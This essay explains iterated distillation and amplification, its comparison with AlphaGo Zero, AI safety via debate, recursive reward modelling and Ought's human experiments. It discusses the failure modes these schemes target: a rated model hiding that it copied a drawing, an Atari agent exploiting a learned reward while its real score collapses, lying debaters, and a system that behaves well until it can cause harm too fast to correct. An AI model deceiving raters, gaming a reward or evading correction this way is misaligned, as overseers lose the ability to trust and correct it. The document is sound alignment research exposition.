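| 1 | Which design costs less over 30 years? | Cost of building the tram? £600 million. Cost of running it? £12 million a year. Cost of building the bus lanes? £150 million. Cost of running them? £22 million a year. | The bus lanes, £810 million against £960 million |
| 1 | Which design saves passengers more time? | Daily trips by tram? 60,000. Minutes saved on each? 9. Daily trips by bus? 50,000. Minutes saved on each? 6. | The tram, 9,000 hours a day against 5,000 |
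| 2 | Which design should the city build? | Which costs less over 30 years? The bus lanes, by £150 million. Which saves more time? The tram, by 4,000 hours a day. Does either carry a serious risk? Neither more than the other. | The tram |

In the first round, the person asks for the four costs and does the arithmetic. That person or another does the same for travel time, risks, and many similar comparisons between other designs. A new model then trains on the questions and the combined answers. It learns to compare the cost of two designs in one step, without anyone asking it for the separate figures.

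In the second round, the person can therefore ask the model larger questions. The bus lanes save £150 million over 30 years, or £5 million a year. If the lines run 300 days a year, the tram saves passengers 1.2 million more hours a year. The tram is the better choice if an hour of a passenger's time is worth more than about £4.17. The person decides that it is and recommends the tram, and the next model learns to give this recommendation directly.

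How much an hour of someone's time is worth is a value judgement that facts about trams can't settle. Christiano and his co-authors intended the model to learn such judgements along with the skill of comparing designs. They argued that the human has to take part because the goal exists only in how the human chooses subquestions and weighs the answers. If the city had an exact measure of a good transport system, it could train a model on that measure without the subquestions.

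### Copying answers or seeking approval

The two main ways to carry out the distillation step are imitation and reinforcement learning. In imitation, the person and the assistants produce an answer, and the new model learns to produce the same one. In reinforcement learning, the new model produces its own answer, the person and the assistants rate it, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. In the transport example, an imitating model learns to recommend the tram for the reasons the person gave. A model trained on ratings could produce any report, and would learn to produce whichever kind gets the highest ratings.

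Imitation fails when the model can't do what its teacher does. Christiano gave the example of building a tower of blocks. The teacher stacks them quickly and succeeds 99% of the time, but the model is clumsier, and its tower always falls at that speed. It could succeed by going slowly, but the teacher never goes slowly, so the model has no example to copy. An overseer who rated the model's own towers would reward it for slowing down.

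Ratings have a different weakness. Even an overseer who is smarter than the model can give a high mark to bad work, because the model has information about how it produced the work that the overseer lacks. Suppose the overseer asks for an original drawing, and the model slightly alters an existing one. The model needed to look at only one picture, but the overseer would have to compare the result with every existing picture to be sure it was original. Christiano suggested training the model to point out similarities between its drawing and earlier ones, but this gives the model conflicting objectives, since a useful disclosure may lower its mark.

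*Iterated Distillation and Amplification* arranges training methods on a spectrum from narrow to broad. Imitation is generally the narrowest. Rating each choice a model makes is also fairly narrow, while rewarding the model for the eventual consequences of its actions is broad. With broad methods, a model can discover strategies no human would think of, including harmful ones that score well. The scheme therefore relies on narrow methods for distillation and gets its new abilities from amplification.

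One commenter on the post thought only the imitation version was safe. If each overseer is one person with two copies of the latest model, the model after n rounds is imitating a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people. After ten rounds, the group has 1,023 people. If they are all well-meaning, a good imitation of the group should be too. This argument does not apply to a model that searches for whatever the group will rate highly. Yet Christiano and colleagues expected many important applications to use this rating version, with a reward function learned from the amplified overseer.

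Developers have since trained many language models on human ratings, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano wrote that he had long been interested in iterated amplification as a way to overcome RLHF's fundamental difficulties. One difficulty is judging results. Another is that a system might behave well until it had the chance to do serious harm, and then act too quickly for anyone to correct it.

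### What the proposal needs to work

The loop can succeed only if amplification raises capability and both steps preserve the aims that people intended. A small gain in capability each round may be enough. If ten copies of a model together do only 10% better than one copy alone, the model can still learn from them. Christiano and colleagues compared the copies to a team of people and noted several advantages the copies have. They can work one after another when a task does not divide into parallel parts. Their training also gives them no purpose except the problem in front of them, so their manager does not have to deal with office politics or conflicting incentives. Human organisations outperform individuals even without these advantages.

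The distilled model must also keep some of each gain. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly and amplification raises this to 80%. The loop can continue if the distilled model reaches 78%, but it has stalled if that model only gets back to 70%. To reach the highest levels of ability, amplification has to work at every level below them, because progress would stop at the first level where it failed. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* also makes the strong assumption that at least some human experts are general enough thinkers to eventually solve anything an arbitrarily intelligent system could, given unlimited time, memory and assistants of similar intelligence.

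The argument for alignment is by induction. The person starts with good intentions. If distillation preserves them, the first model has them too. If amplification also preserves them, the person and many copies of that model will act on them when working together, and so will the next model, which is distilled from that group. The same reasoning applies to every later round.

Christiano said that he had not formalised this argument and that fully formalising it might be impossible. He was also concerned about errors that grow from round to round. If the first model had a one-in-a-million chance of harmful behaviour, and each round doubled that chance because the next overseer relies on several copies, such behaviour would be almost certain after 20 rounds. He thought the amplification step would need to meet a stricter standard to prevent this. In 2017, he put the chance at "perhaps as high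 as 50%" that the basic strategy could eventually train safe, state-of-the-art agents with one common kind of reinforcement learning. Ought, a non-profit, began gathering evidence on whether people can use amplification as the proposal requires.

### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues ran the first experiments on problems with exact answers to test whether a model could learn from a target that kept changing, with no outside reward. For each of five tasks, they wrote a short algorithm that splits a question into easier ones. This algorithm replaced the human, H.

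| Task | What the model receives | What it has to find | How H splits the question | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | A rule that rearranges 64 items | Where an item ends up after up to 63 uses of the rule | Find where half the uses lead, then continue from there | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | 64 variables, some defined by a number and some by two earlier variables | The value of one variable | Look up its definition, then find the variables it depends on | 6,000 |
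| Wildcard search | A function that gives −1, 0 or 1 for each string of six binary digits | The sum over all strings that fit a pattern such as `0**1**` | Replace the first star with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | A network of 64 points and 128 one-way links | The distance from one point to another | Find the next point on the way, get the distance from there, and add one | 24,000 |
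| Union find | 64 points connected into separate trees, each with one labelled point | The label in a given point's tree | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask for the label from there | 20,000 |

A small version of the first task uses a rule that sends 1 to 4, 4 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 3, and 3 to 1. To find where 1 ends up after four uses, H asks the model where 1 ends up after two uses and gets 2. H then asks where 2 ends up after two more uses and gets 3, which is the correct answer for all four. Once the model has learned to give four-step answers directly, H can combine two of them to get an eight-step answer. Five doublings go from one use of the rule to 32.

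H never sees the whole problem. It can ask for simple facts, such as where the rule sends a single item, and always gets the correct answer. It must ask the model every harder question. If the model's answers contradict each other, H can return a question mark instead of a result.

Real human time would be expensive, so the researchers also tested a way to use less of it by training a second model, H′, to imitate H. Four processes ran at once. H answered some sample questions with A's help, and the program recorded every subquestion and answer. H′ trained on these records. H′ also took H's place and worked with A to answer a much larger number of questions, and A trained on the results. Both models learned by imitation, H′ to split questions and combine answers, and A to give the final answer without splitting the question.

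The shortest-path task needed a less direct method, because H can't tell whether the model's proposed next point is the best one. H gets a second candidate by asking the model again or picking a random neighbour. If both are possible next steps, H asks the model how far each is from the destination and keeps the closer one. The answers improve through many such comparisons, even though the distances are the model's own estimates and may be wrong at first.

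Training began with problems of size 8, such as a network of eight points. Whenever A could predict at least 85% of the answers that H′ and A had produced together, the program made the problems larger, up to size 64. H′ used an average of A's recent versions to keep the target from shifting too abruptly.

For comparison, the researchers trained models on the same five tasks by ordinary supervised learning, in which a model is shown many questions with the correct answers. With iterated amplification, A learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than the supervised models. Training A also took about twice as much computation per question, since H′ and A had to produce the answers that A learned from. The researchers had not expected iterated amplification to outperform supervised learning, because the supervised models received the correct answers and A did not.

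Supervised learning took tens of millions of examples, while amplification called H between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task. Learning to split a question was much easier than learning to answer it. The researchers expected the same of realistic tasks, though they thought imitating a person would take far more examples and perhaps a high-quality language model.

In the permutation task, the researchers measured the accuracy of A alone and of H′ and A together. A was always somewhat less accurate than the combination it was learning from. The combination was slightly less accurate on each new level of difficulty than A was on the level below, because it needed several correct answers from A at once. For example, if A is right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, two answers will both be right only about 96% of the time. A still learned to follow the rule through dozens of uses, so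 errors at one level did not prevent it from learning the next.

The researchers could measure A's accuracy because ordinary programs solve all five problems exactly. They used the correct answers to score A and to train the supervised models, but not to train A. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes the correct answers as solutions "which we pretend we don't know". This was a sensible way to test the training method, because without known answers nobody could have told whether A had learned the right answers or a consistent mistake.

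Christiano and his co-authors chose tasks for which someone could write down a reliable way to split every question. In wildcard search, for example, two correct sums always add up to the correct total. But a person comparing transport designs may leave out an important subquestion and make a bad choice even if the answers to all the others are correct. The researchers acknowledged that their results did not show whether people can break down interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn the messier ways people would do it.

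OpenAI had also chosen the training questions so that every subquestion H might ask was reasonably likely to appear among them. For a real task, the designers would have to work out which subquestions people will ask and make sure the model gets enough practice on them. The experiment used only imitation, so it did not test the version based on ratings. It also could not show whether a model keeps its overseer's aims, because adding up a set of numbers involves no value judgement that training could distort. OpenAI had not yet put a person in the role of H. It planned to do so in later work and expected this to introduce complications.

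## How the two procedures were compared, and where they match

Christiano had already described the loop in iterated amplification when AlphaGo Zero gave him a working example of it. Later researchers sometimes used the comparison as evidence that a method would work, and sometimes only to explain the method.

### Christiano's argument

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano called the program a "proof-of-concept" of a promising alignment strategy. He matches the network's policy output, p, to a weak policy A, the only function that the simplest form of his proposal has to train. He matches tree search to the process that calls A many times.

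Christiano added a more precise version, in which A is the pair (p, v) and amplification is tree search plus a rollout to see who wins. Outside Go, A might answer questions by splitting them into parts and answering those. Or it might update a "cognitive workspace", like a page of working notes, so that calling A many times in a row would amount to thinking for longer.

He thought this structure mattered for alignment because of where the goal comes from. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a reward function, and nobody knows how to write one that captures what people care about. AlphaGo Zero, in his description, starts instead from a procedure that improves a policy, and repeats it until the policy approaches a fixed point, where applying the procedure and training on the result no longer changes the policy.

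The earlier example with three moves reaches a fixed point quickly. The first search turned priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into 0.2, 0.8 and 0. A second search, starting from those, gives every visit to the second move, so the next target is 0, 1 and 0. A third search returns the same numbers, and the policy stops changing. But the policy would have stopped in the same place even if the third move had been a forced win, because the search never visited it. AlphaGo Zero adds noise to its priors to avoid this. A loop of questions and answers could also settle on a wrong answer that the person and the model agree on.

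Christiano argued that if someone finds a way to improve a policy while preserving its alignment, repeating that improvement could produce a policy that is both very powerful and aligned. AlphaGo Zero demonstrates the repetition but not the alignment-preserving step, since Christiano conceded that tree search would not preserve alignment in the real world. He thought finding that step was a tractable problem that researchers could study with existing machine learning or with groups of people. They could even test a candidate by building it into AlphaGo Zero's architecture. He thought this work might get them much of the way to an aligned AI system if powerful systems turned out to look like AlphaGo Zero.

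In Go, the improvement procedure itself depends on a reward, because the search selects for moves that lead to high values, and those values come from wins and losses. His contrast with reward functions is therefore less sharp than it sounds.

AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, observed that people often judge a Go program only by its ability to win, and so do not separate alignment from capability. AlexMennen argued that the analogy can still separate them. For example, if a programming mistake made the scoring code count captured stones instead of territory, search, self-play and training would run as before. The program's training score would keep rising as it became very good at capturing stones, but it would lose games of Go that it could have won.

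### Cotra's explanation

Ajeya Cotra's 2018 guest post, the source of the short algorithm in the previous section, introduces AlphaGo Zero before the proposal, so readers see amplification and distillation in an existing program before meeting them in a scheme that nobody has built. Cotra used the comparison to explain the scheme, not as the basis of the case for it, and left the conditions for the scheme's success as open assumptions.

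The comparison helps explain how a scheme that relies on narrow training methods could still gain new abilities. AlphaGo Zero's policy learns only by imitation, but it helped produce play beyond any human's because the process it imitated was stronger than the policy itself.

In Cotra's example, the first model imitates a human personal assistant, writing emails and planning meetings about as well as the person does. It has no new skills, but it runs faster and in many copies. The human assistant can ask one copy to schedule a client's team meetings, another to choose lunch, and a third to balance the client's budget. Together they do better work than the human could alone, much as a chief executive gets more done with a large staff. The next model then learns from the group.

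Cotra herself pointed out one difference from Go. Tree search is a simple algorithm, and it is easy to see why looking further ahead improves on the network's first choice. The person with the assistants follows no fixed algorithm and has to decide each time what to delegate and how to use the results.

The two procedures also start differently, AlphaGo Zero with random play and Cotra's with a first model assumed to have nearly human ability. She acknowledged that this was more than imitation learning could deliver at the time. Random play was enough for Go because the program could use wins and losses to improve. The assistant has no such signal, so its first model must already have both the basic skills and the right aims.

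### The parts side by side

| AlphaGo Zero | Iterated amplification | Match | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's policy output, p | Model A | Close | Both are fast and learn to predict the result of a slow process that calls them many times. |
| Visit counts, which give π | The overseer's combined answer | Close | Both serve as the training target, and both get better as the fast model does. |
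| Training p on π | Distillation by imitation | Close | Both are supervised learning. Distillation by ratings has no equivalent in the Go program. |
| Tree search | A person deliberating with copies of A | Loose | The search follows a fixed rule. The person chooses how to split each question and may choose badly. |
| The network choosing moves for both players | Copies of A answering subquestions | Loose | One model fills every role in both loops, but the opponent in Go looks for refutations and the copies are there to help. |
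| Random starting network | First useful model | Loose | Both loops can start from random settings, but amplification first has to learn from an unaided person. |
| The network's value output, v, and the game result, z | No counterpart | Failure | No outside result shows whether the combined answer was right. |
| Rules of Go | Human judgement | Failure | The rules settle every finished game exactly. The person can be wrong, and the model then learns the mistake. |

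Charlie Steiner, commenting on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, first objected that A had no interesting tree to search. He withdrew the objection when he realised that the tree consists of questions and their subquestions, and said the analogy was then much tighter. Branches in Go are possible futures, though, and the search can discard most of them, whereas the branches of a decomposed question are usually parts of the answer. Leaving out the running costs of a tram line, for example, makes the estimate of its total cost wrong.

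### What the policy and the value learn from

AlphaGo Zero's policy learns from the search, and its value output learns from the game result. Only the game result comes from outside the program. Iterated amplification has a counterpart to the search, since A learns from the person working with A, but it has no counterpart to the game result.

The choice between a tram and bus lanes shows what can go wrong without a check against real outcomes. The model estimated 60,000 tram trips a day, which made the tram worth its extra cost if an hour of a passenger's time was worth more than about £4.17. Suppose the true figure would be 45,000. The tram would then save 6,750 hours a day instead of 9,000, and its lead over the buses would shrink from 4,000 hours to 1,750. An hour would have to be worth about £9.52 to justify the tram. A city that values an hour at £7 should build the bus lanes, but the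 person, relying on the model's estimate, recommends the tram, and the next model learns to do the same. More rounds would make the recommendation faster but wouldn't correct the trip estimate unless someone thought to question it. The equivalent of AlphaGo Zero's training on finished games would be to build the tram thousands of times and count the passengers.

Christiano's phrase about a rollout makes this difference harder to see. In *fig's shortform*, fig checked the phrase against DeepMind's paper and disputed it. AlphaGo Zero's search uses no rollouts. The phrase could refer to the self-play game, which continues until one side wins, but Silver and colleagues treat the winner as part of policy evaluation. Christiano placed the rollout in the amplification step, which corresponds to policy improvement. The game's result enters the loop later, as a label for training v, so someone who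 copied only the amplification step into another field would leave out the result.

Steiner had raised the same issue. He wrote that tree search works as amplification partly because someone eventually wins, which keeps p from departing from reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general and more likely to be stable, and said this concern was part of the reason for the 2018 experiments. Another reader asked whether A is grounded too, since at the bottom of the chain a person answers with no model to consult. Steiner agreed that this grounds the training data, but replied that a simulated game still gives a signal that A does not have.

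AlphaGo Zero's training loop relies on the result of each finished game, which is determined by the rules and reflects every mistake made along the way. Iterated amplification relies instead on a person's answers to questions small enough to manage alone. If those answers are right and the person combines them correctly, the final answer is also right, but nothing tests it separately.

### Debate as a game between two systems

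AlphaGo Zero combines self-play with the loop of search and imitation, but either can be used without the other. Christiano later noted that MuZero used the loop on single-player games. His own proposal does not use competition between players, though *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) bases a proposal on it.

In a debate, two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and that system wins. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

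Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are advising a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument on which the debaters think the decision depends, not a full comparison of the two places.

Debate was modelled on games like Go. If AlphaZero proposes a move, only a player of similar strength can judge it directly. But a second copy can answer with its best reply, the first can answer that, and so on to the end of the game, when a novice can see who has won. Irving and colleagues described AlphaZero as a debate in which the rules of Go replace the human judge, and said this gave them confidence that debate could reach superhuman performance. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) also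 presents such games as some evidence that debate could compete with other problem-solving methods.

Both papers thus use Go as evidence, and it supports a claim about capability. Moves in Go can be bad but not dishonest, and the rules penalize a bad move whether or not anyone notices it. A false statement in a debate loses only if the other side exposes it and the judge follows the explanation.

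#### What a weak judge can settle

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute, to ask which problems a limited judge could settle. A judge who answers questions alone corresponds to the class P, problems that a computer can solve quickly. A judge who checks a proposed answer corresponds to NP, problems whose solutions are quick to check. With ideal debaters and enough turns, the same limited judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE is believed to be much larger than P or NP.

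Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are six primes up to 16, but suppose Alice says there are seven. She has to say how many are in each half, so she claims four up to 8, which is true, and three from 9 to 16, which is false. Bob picks the second half. She then claims one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob picks the second half again. After four splits, she has to say that 15 is prime, and the judge only needs to know that 15 is 3 × 5. A debate about a billion numbers would need about 30 splits.

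PSPACE also connects debate to iterated amplification, because it can be defined through either games between opponents or questions that call on subquestions. Irving and colleagues discovered debate while trying to understand amplification better, and they argued that both could benefit from the kind of iteration AlphaZero uses. In amplification, a person has to think of the subquestion that would expose an error, whereas in debate a system as strong as the one that made the error has an incentive to find it.

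In "AI Safety via Debate", Irving, Christiano and Amodei presented the mathematics as an analogy, because it assumes perfect debaters and a judge who never errs. They also knew of no theory that explained why self-play should settle on the best strategy. Two debaters might both become honest and lose the habit of catching lies, which would let one of them start lying again.

#### The experiment with handwritten digits

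The paper's one experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. They could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about what a pixel showed.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest debater's win rate, liar not committed to a digit | Honest debater's win rate, liar committed to a digit |
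|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the version on the right, the liar had to name a digit at the start. The researchers played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits, and the liar won overall if it won any of these games. The honest debater still did well because it could choose pixels that ruled out the digit the liar had named. Its advantage was much smaller when the liar didn't have to commit to a digit.

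The debaters chose pixels by tree search, with 10,000 simulations per move and a version of AlphaGo Zero's search formula. They had no neural network to guide the search and learned nothing from one game to the next. The experiment therefore tested whether strong play favours honesty with this judge, but not whether self-play can train honest debaters. The judge had also learned from correctly labelled images, and such labels would not be available for a question whose answer nobody knows.

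Most of the successful lies involved the digits 8 and 9, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues thought this was probably because the debaters could reveal only the pixels that made up the digit. An honest debater could not refute the 8 by pointing to an empty spot where an 8 would have a line. The rules of the debate affected how often the honest debater won, even though neither side could fake the facts it revealed.

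### Recursive reward modelling

Another 2018 proposal, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues), keeps the human as an evaluator and provides better tools for the job. It starts with a reward model, a network that learns from a user's feedback to predict how good an outcome is. A second system, the agent, learns to produce outcomes that the reward model scores highly. When outcomes become too hard for the user to judge, agents from earlier rounds help evaluate them.

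Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take the user too long. Earlier agents could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, and the user would rate the novel with their help. Each of those tasks is easier than writing a novel, and the user can train agents for them in the same way. However, if the user forgets to have some aspect of the novel checked, the agent may write that aspect in any way. Leike and colleagues describe the method as an instance of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling instead of imitation.

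They used Go as inspiration and illustration, not as evidence that the method would work. They wanted AI systems to find solutions like move 37, a move by the first AlphaGo that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in its favour, but not to score well by exploiting a flaw in the reward. Both look surprising at first. In Go, the end of the game shows whether a surprising move was good, but a learned reward may give a high score to either a good solution or an exploit.

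They reproduced an Atari experiment that shows the second case. An agent trained against a reward model that no longer received feedback. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its real score in the game collapsed. The researchers could see the collapse because Atari games have a real score.

Leike and colleagues also drew a parallel with Go. They imagined a system that estimates how many pineapples there are in Denmark by asking for the population, the number each person eats in a year, and how long shops store them. With made-up answers of 6 million people, one pineapple each and one week, the estimate is about 115,000. A new model could learn to give that number without asking the subquestions. They compared this model to a value network that estimates the result of a tree search. The distilled model therefore corresponds to v, whereas Christiano's simplest version matched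 it to p.

Either parallel makes sense, since an answer can be a choice or an estimate. But v learns from the results of finished games, while the pineapple model would learn only from the combined estimate, so it would also learn any error in the population figure.

### Reasoning models

Interest in the comparison returned with reasoning models, language models that work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, did better on a hard mathematics test the more computation it used for each question, which is a form of amplification.

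Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, proposed the matching distillation step in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). A developer could take a model such as GPT-4o, let it reason at length, and train a second model to give the final answers without the reasoning. The second model could then reason at length from a better starting point, and the cycle could repeat. Ord called AlphaGo Zero a proof of concept for this process, because a small team had used the process to far surpass the best earlier programs.

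He also reported that after the 40-day run in Go, the distilled network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search, about the level of a human professional, and 5,185 with search. By the usual Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. The loop had levelled off because the network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting the search, even though the search still improved greatly on the network. In this sense AlphaGo Zero never reached the exact fixed point in Christiano's description.

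Eric Jang, who trained in neural networks for robotics, also made observations about capability, but he was more struck than Ord by how much the network does absorb. In *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026), he said it had always been mysterious to him how a ten-layer network can "amortize" such a deep search, meaning that it does the heavy computation during training and then needs little to produce the result. He also noted that KataGo, an open-source program from 2020, cut the computation needed to train a strong Go player from scratch by a factor of 40.

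Ord was unsure that the loop would work for language models. It might level off early, need a larger model each round, or take years of engineering. When revising *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that October, Ord (2025) added that nobody had yet seen a laboratory use the method successfully on language models, and called this a reason for caution. He also thought it might work in mathematics and programming but not elsewhere. A computer can often check the answer in those two fields, as it can in Go.

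Ord discussed how the loop could affect the speed of progress and who would know about it. A company could run many rounds internally and develop a far more capable model than anyone outside realised, since the EU's AI Act requires oversight only once a model is on the market. He recommended that companies disclose what their systems can do and how they plan to improve them. He presented the loop, which Christiano had proposed as a way to keep powerful systems aligned, as a reason for governments to watch developers more closely.

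Ord's version also involves no person. A reasoning model chooses its own subquestions and weighs the answers, so human values do not enter in the way Christiano intended. Because a computer checks the answers, the process resembles AlphaGo Zero more closely than Christiano's proposal does, and the Go results are better evidence that it could produce capable systems. The system's aims, however, depend on what the first model had learned and what the checks reward.

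## The amplification step: whether more deliberation gives better answers

Amplification has to produce better answers than the model gives by itself. Search does this for AlphaGo Zero. In a tournament that allowed 5 seconds of thinking per move, Silver and colleagues found that its network was rated 2,130 Elo points higher with search than without it.

The estimate that the network would win one game in 200,000 comes from the Elo formula, in which the weaker player's expected share of wins is 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)), where D is the gap in rating points. The estimate is an extrapolation from ratings based on matches among several programs. Nobody has played enough games to test it directly, because the matchup is so one-sided.

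This gap is probably larger than the one the network learned from in training. At the speed of the first training run, a 5-second search could run about 20,000 simulations, while each search in training used 1,600. The network alone was also strong. It rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which searched with 176 graphics processors and had beaten the European champion, so the network should win about 37% of games between them.

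### Why looking ahead corrects mistakes

Suppose the network values a move for Black at +0.3, but its estimate doesn't reflect a reply by White that captures a large group of Black's stones. When the search tries that reply, the network values the resulting position at −0.7 for Black, and the average value of Black's move falls to (0.3 − 0.7) / 2 = −0.2. If the next eight simulations follow the same reply and also return about −0.7, the average after ten is −0.6, and the search turns to other moves. The search can correct the network's first estimate as long as the network gives a low value to the position after the capture.

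This works because the rules give the exact position after every move. An evaluation ten moves ahead may be wrong, but it applies to the position those ten moves produce. There is no similar guarantee that an assistant's figure for the running costs of a tram line applies to that line, and the figure may be correct for a different kind of tram.

### When search fails to improve the policy

The search's visit counts look like a rule of thumb, but Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that they approximate the solution to a precise problem:

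```
choose y to maximise   Σ q(a)·y(a) − λ·KL(p, y)

where   KL(p, y) = Σ p(a)·log( p(a) / y(a) )
and     λ = c·√N / (A + N)
```

Here y is the improved policy, p is the network's policy, and q(a) is the average value the search has found for move a. A is the number of legal moves, N is the number of simulations, and c is the constant from the search formula. The first term favours moves with high values. The second, weighted by λ, penalises moving away from p. Once the simulations outnumber the legal moves, λ shrinks as the search continues, so the values count for more relative to p.

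In the earlier example, three moves had priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and values of −0.2, +0.4 and 0. Ten simulations gave search probabilities of 0.2, 0.8 and 0. The exact solution is about 0.21, 0.74 and 0.05 for ten simulations, and 0.03, 0.96 and 0.01 for a thousand. The visit counts from ten simulations are close to the exact solution, but they give the third move a probability of zero. The exact solution never does this, because the penalty becomes infinite if a move with a nonzero prior gets a probability of zero.

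Grill and colleagues also put a limit on the error. If the exact solution stays fixed during the search and every move starts with one extra visit, no move's probability can be off by more than (A − 1) / (A + N). With Go's 362 possible moves (A), that limit is 18 percentage points after 1,600 simulations (N) and 96 points after 16, which is almost no guarantee.

Grill and colleagues gave three reasons why short searches do badly. A good move found late needs many more visits before the counts reflect it. A small number of visits can only express coarse fractions, such as multiples of 10%. And a move with no visits gets no credit, however good it is. When they used the exact solution in place of the counts, the program performed well at every search length they tried.

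A short search can even make play worse. *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three moves worth 0, 0 and 1. The network assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so a player who followed the network would score 0.2 on average. If the player instead examines only the two most probable moves and chooses the better one, the score falls to 0. The player evaluates both moves correctly, but the search leaves out the only move worth 1.

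Danihelka and colleagues point out that the random noise in AlphaGo Zero's priors doesn't guarantee an improvement either, since it can make an optimal policy worse. They instead draw the candidates at random, without repeats, in proportion to the network's probabilities. In the example, the third move is then one of the two candidates about 49% of the time, so a player who always took the better candidate would score 0.49.

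The full method chooses a move by combining each candidate's value with its prior and the random number used in the draw (a "Gumbel" variable, after the statistician Emil Gumbel). Without the values, this would be the same as sampling a move from the network. Adding the values can only change the choice to a move with a higher value, so the average score can't fall as long as the values are correct.

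Danihelka and colleagues tested this on a 9 × 9 Go board. MuZero learned nothing useful when it trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while their modified version learned reliably with two. On the full board, with 400 simulations, the modified version did at least as well as the original. So the original search works when it is long enough to cover most of the sensible moves, but a short search works only if the moves it examines are chosen carefully. The official with the pension plan has the same problem if she has time for only two questions. If she spends both on assumptions she already doubts, she won't learn anything about the one she hasn't noticed.

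### How much training can replace search

A network is trained once, but search must be run again on every move. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far training and search can replace each other, using AlphaZero on the connection game Hex. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved 2,800 versions of them during training, and rated those versions by playing them against each other. The strongest matched MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards of these sizes.

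On the 9 × 9 board, a network trained ten times as much needed about one-fifteenth as much search to play at the same strength. For example, a network that needed a 64-node search would need only about four nodes after ten times the training. At the same rate, it would match its old strength without lookahead after about 34 times the training.

Jones was surprised by the result at first, having expected that improving play would take much less computation during play than during training. Jones's explanation is that a search only has to solve the position on the board, whereas training has to improve the network on every position it might meet. If the Hex rate applied to Go, which nobody has shown, replacing a search of 20,000 simulations with more training would take about 4,500 times as much training.

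Jones also found that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the games. Christiano pointed out to Jones that the same result holds in a simple game where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. Jones wondered whether a Hex player in effect has a pool of strategies that grows with compute, but treated the similarity as a coincidence until someone could test other games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes a similar steady rise in strength with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but not the trade-off between training compute and search compute.

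If amplification works like drawing more numbers, it depends on being able to tell which number is highest. This is easy in the toy game, and a Hex program can find out which option is best by playing. A hundred drafts of a pension plan are better than one only if somebody can pick out the best.

### People working on small pieces

Ought studied amplification by people, which it called factored cognition. In this approach, people solve a large problem by doing small tasks that don't require them to know the purpose of the whole.

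Researchers working with Ought tried a version of it in late 2018. They gave 103 volunteer programmers mathematical puzzles that would take one person 20 to 90 minutes to solve. Each programmer worked for ten minutes, then handed the code and notes to someone new to the problem. The programmers started 40 puzzles, worked for 48 hours in total, and solved four.

The average puzzle got 72 minutes of work, about what one person might have needed. But the work was spread unevenly, and 15 of the 40 puzzles had at most five players, so some failed partly because too few people joined to finish them. There was also no matched group of people working alone.

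The individual attempts are more informative than the total. Forty-one people worked on one puzzle in turn, and a mistake in a single line of code remained at the end, probably because nobody could both understand the program and find the error in ten minutes. Some players spent their whole turn reading ten pages of notes. One player made the most progress when the previous person had left a specific next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which needs no knowledge of the rest of the puzzle.

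Ought (2020) then tested whether people could judge an argument without seeing all of it. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and supported those with quotations. A second expert added quotations that might undermine each step. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The method accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

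Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 of these arguments.

| What the argument contained | Accuracy | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 8% | 100% |
| The claim and quotations | 65% | 36% | 82% |
| The claim, smaller claims and quotations | 69% | 42% | 91% |

Accuracy rises with each layer, but Ought chose the pass marks after seeing the results, to accept as many true claims as possible while rarely accepting false ones. Accuracy for the largest arguments was 59% with a more ordinary choice, which used the 25th percentile of the judges' estimates and a pass mark of 50%. The data could not show whether the third row is really better than the second.

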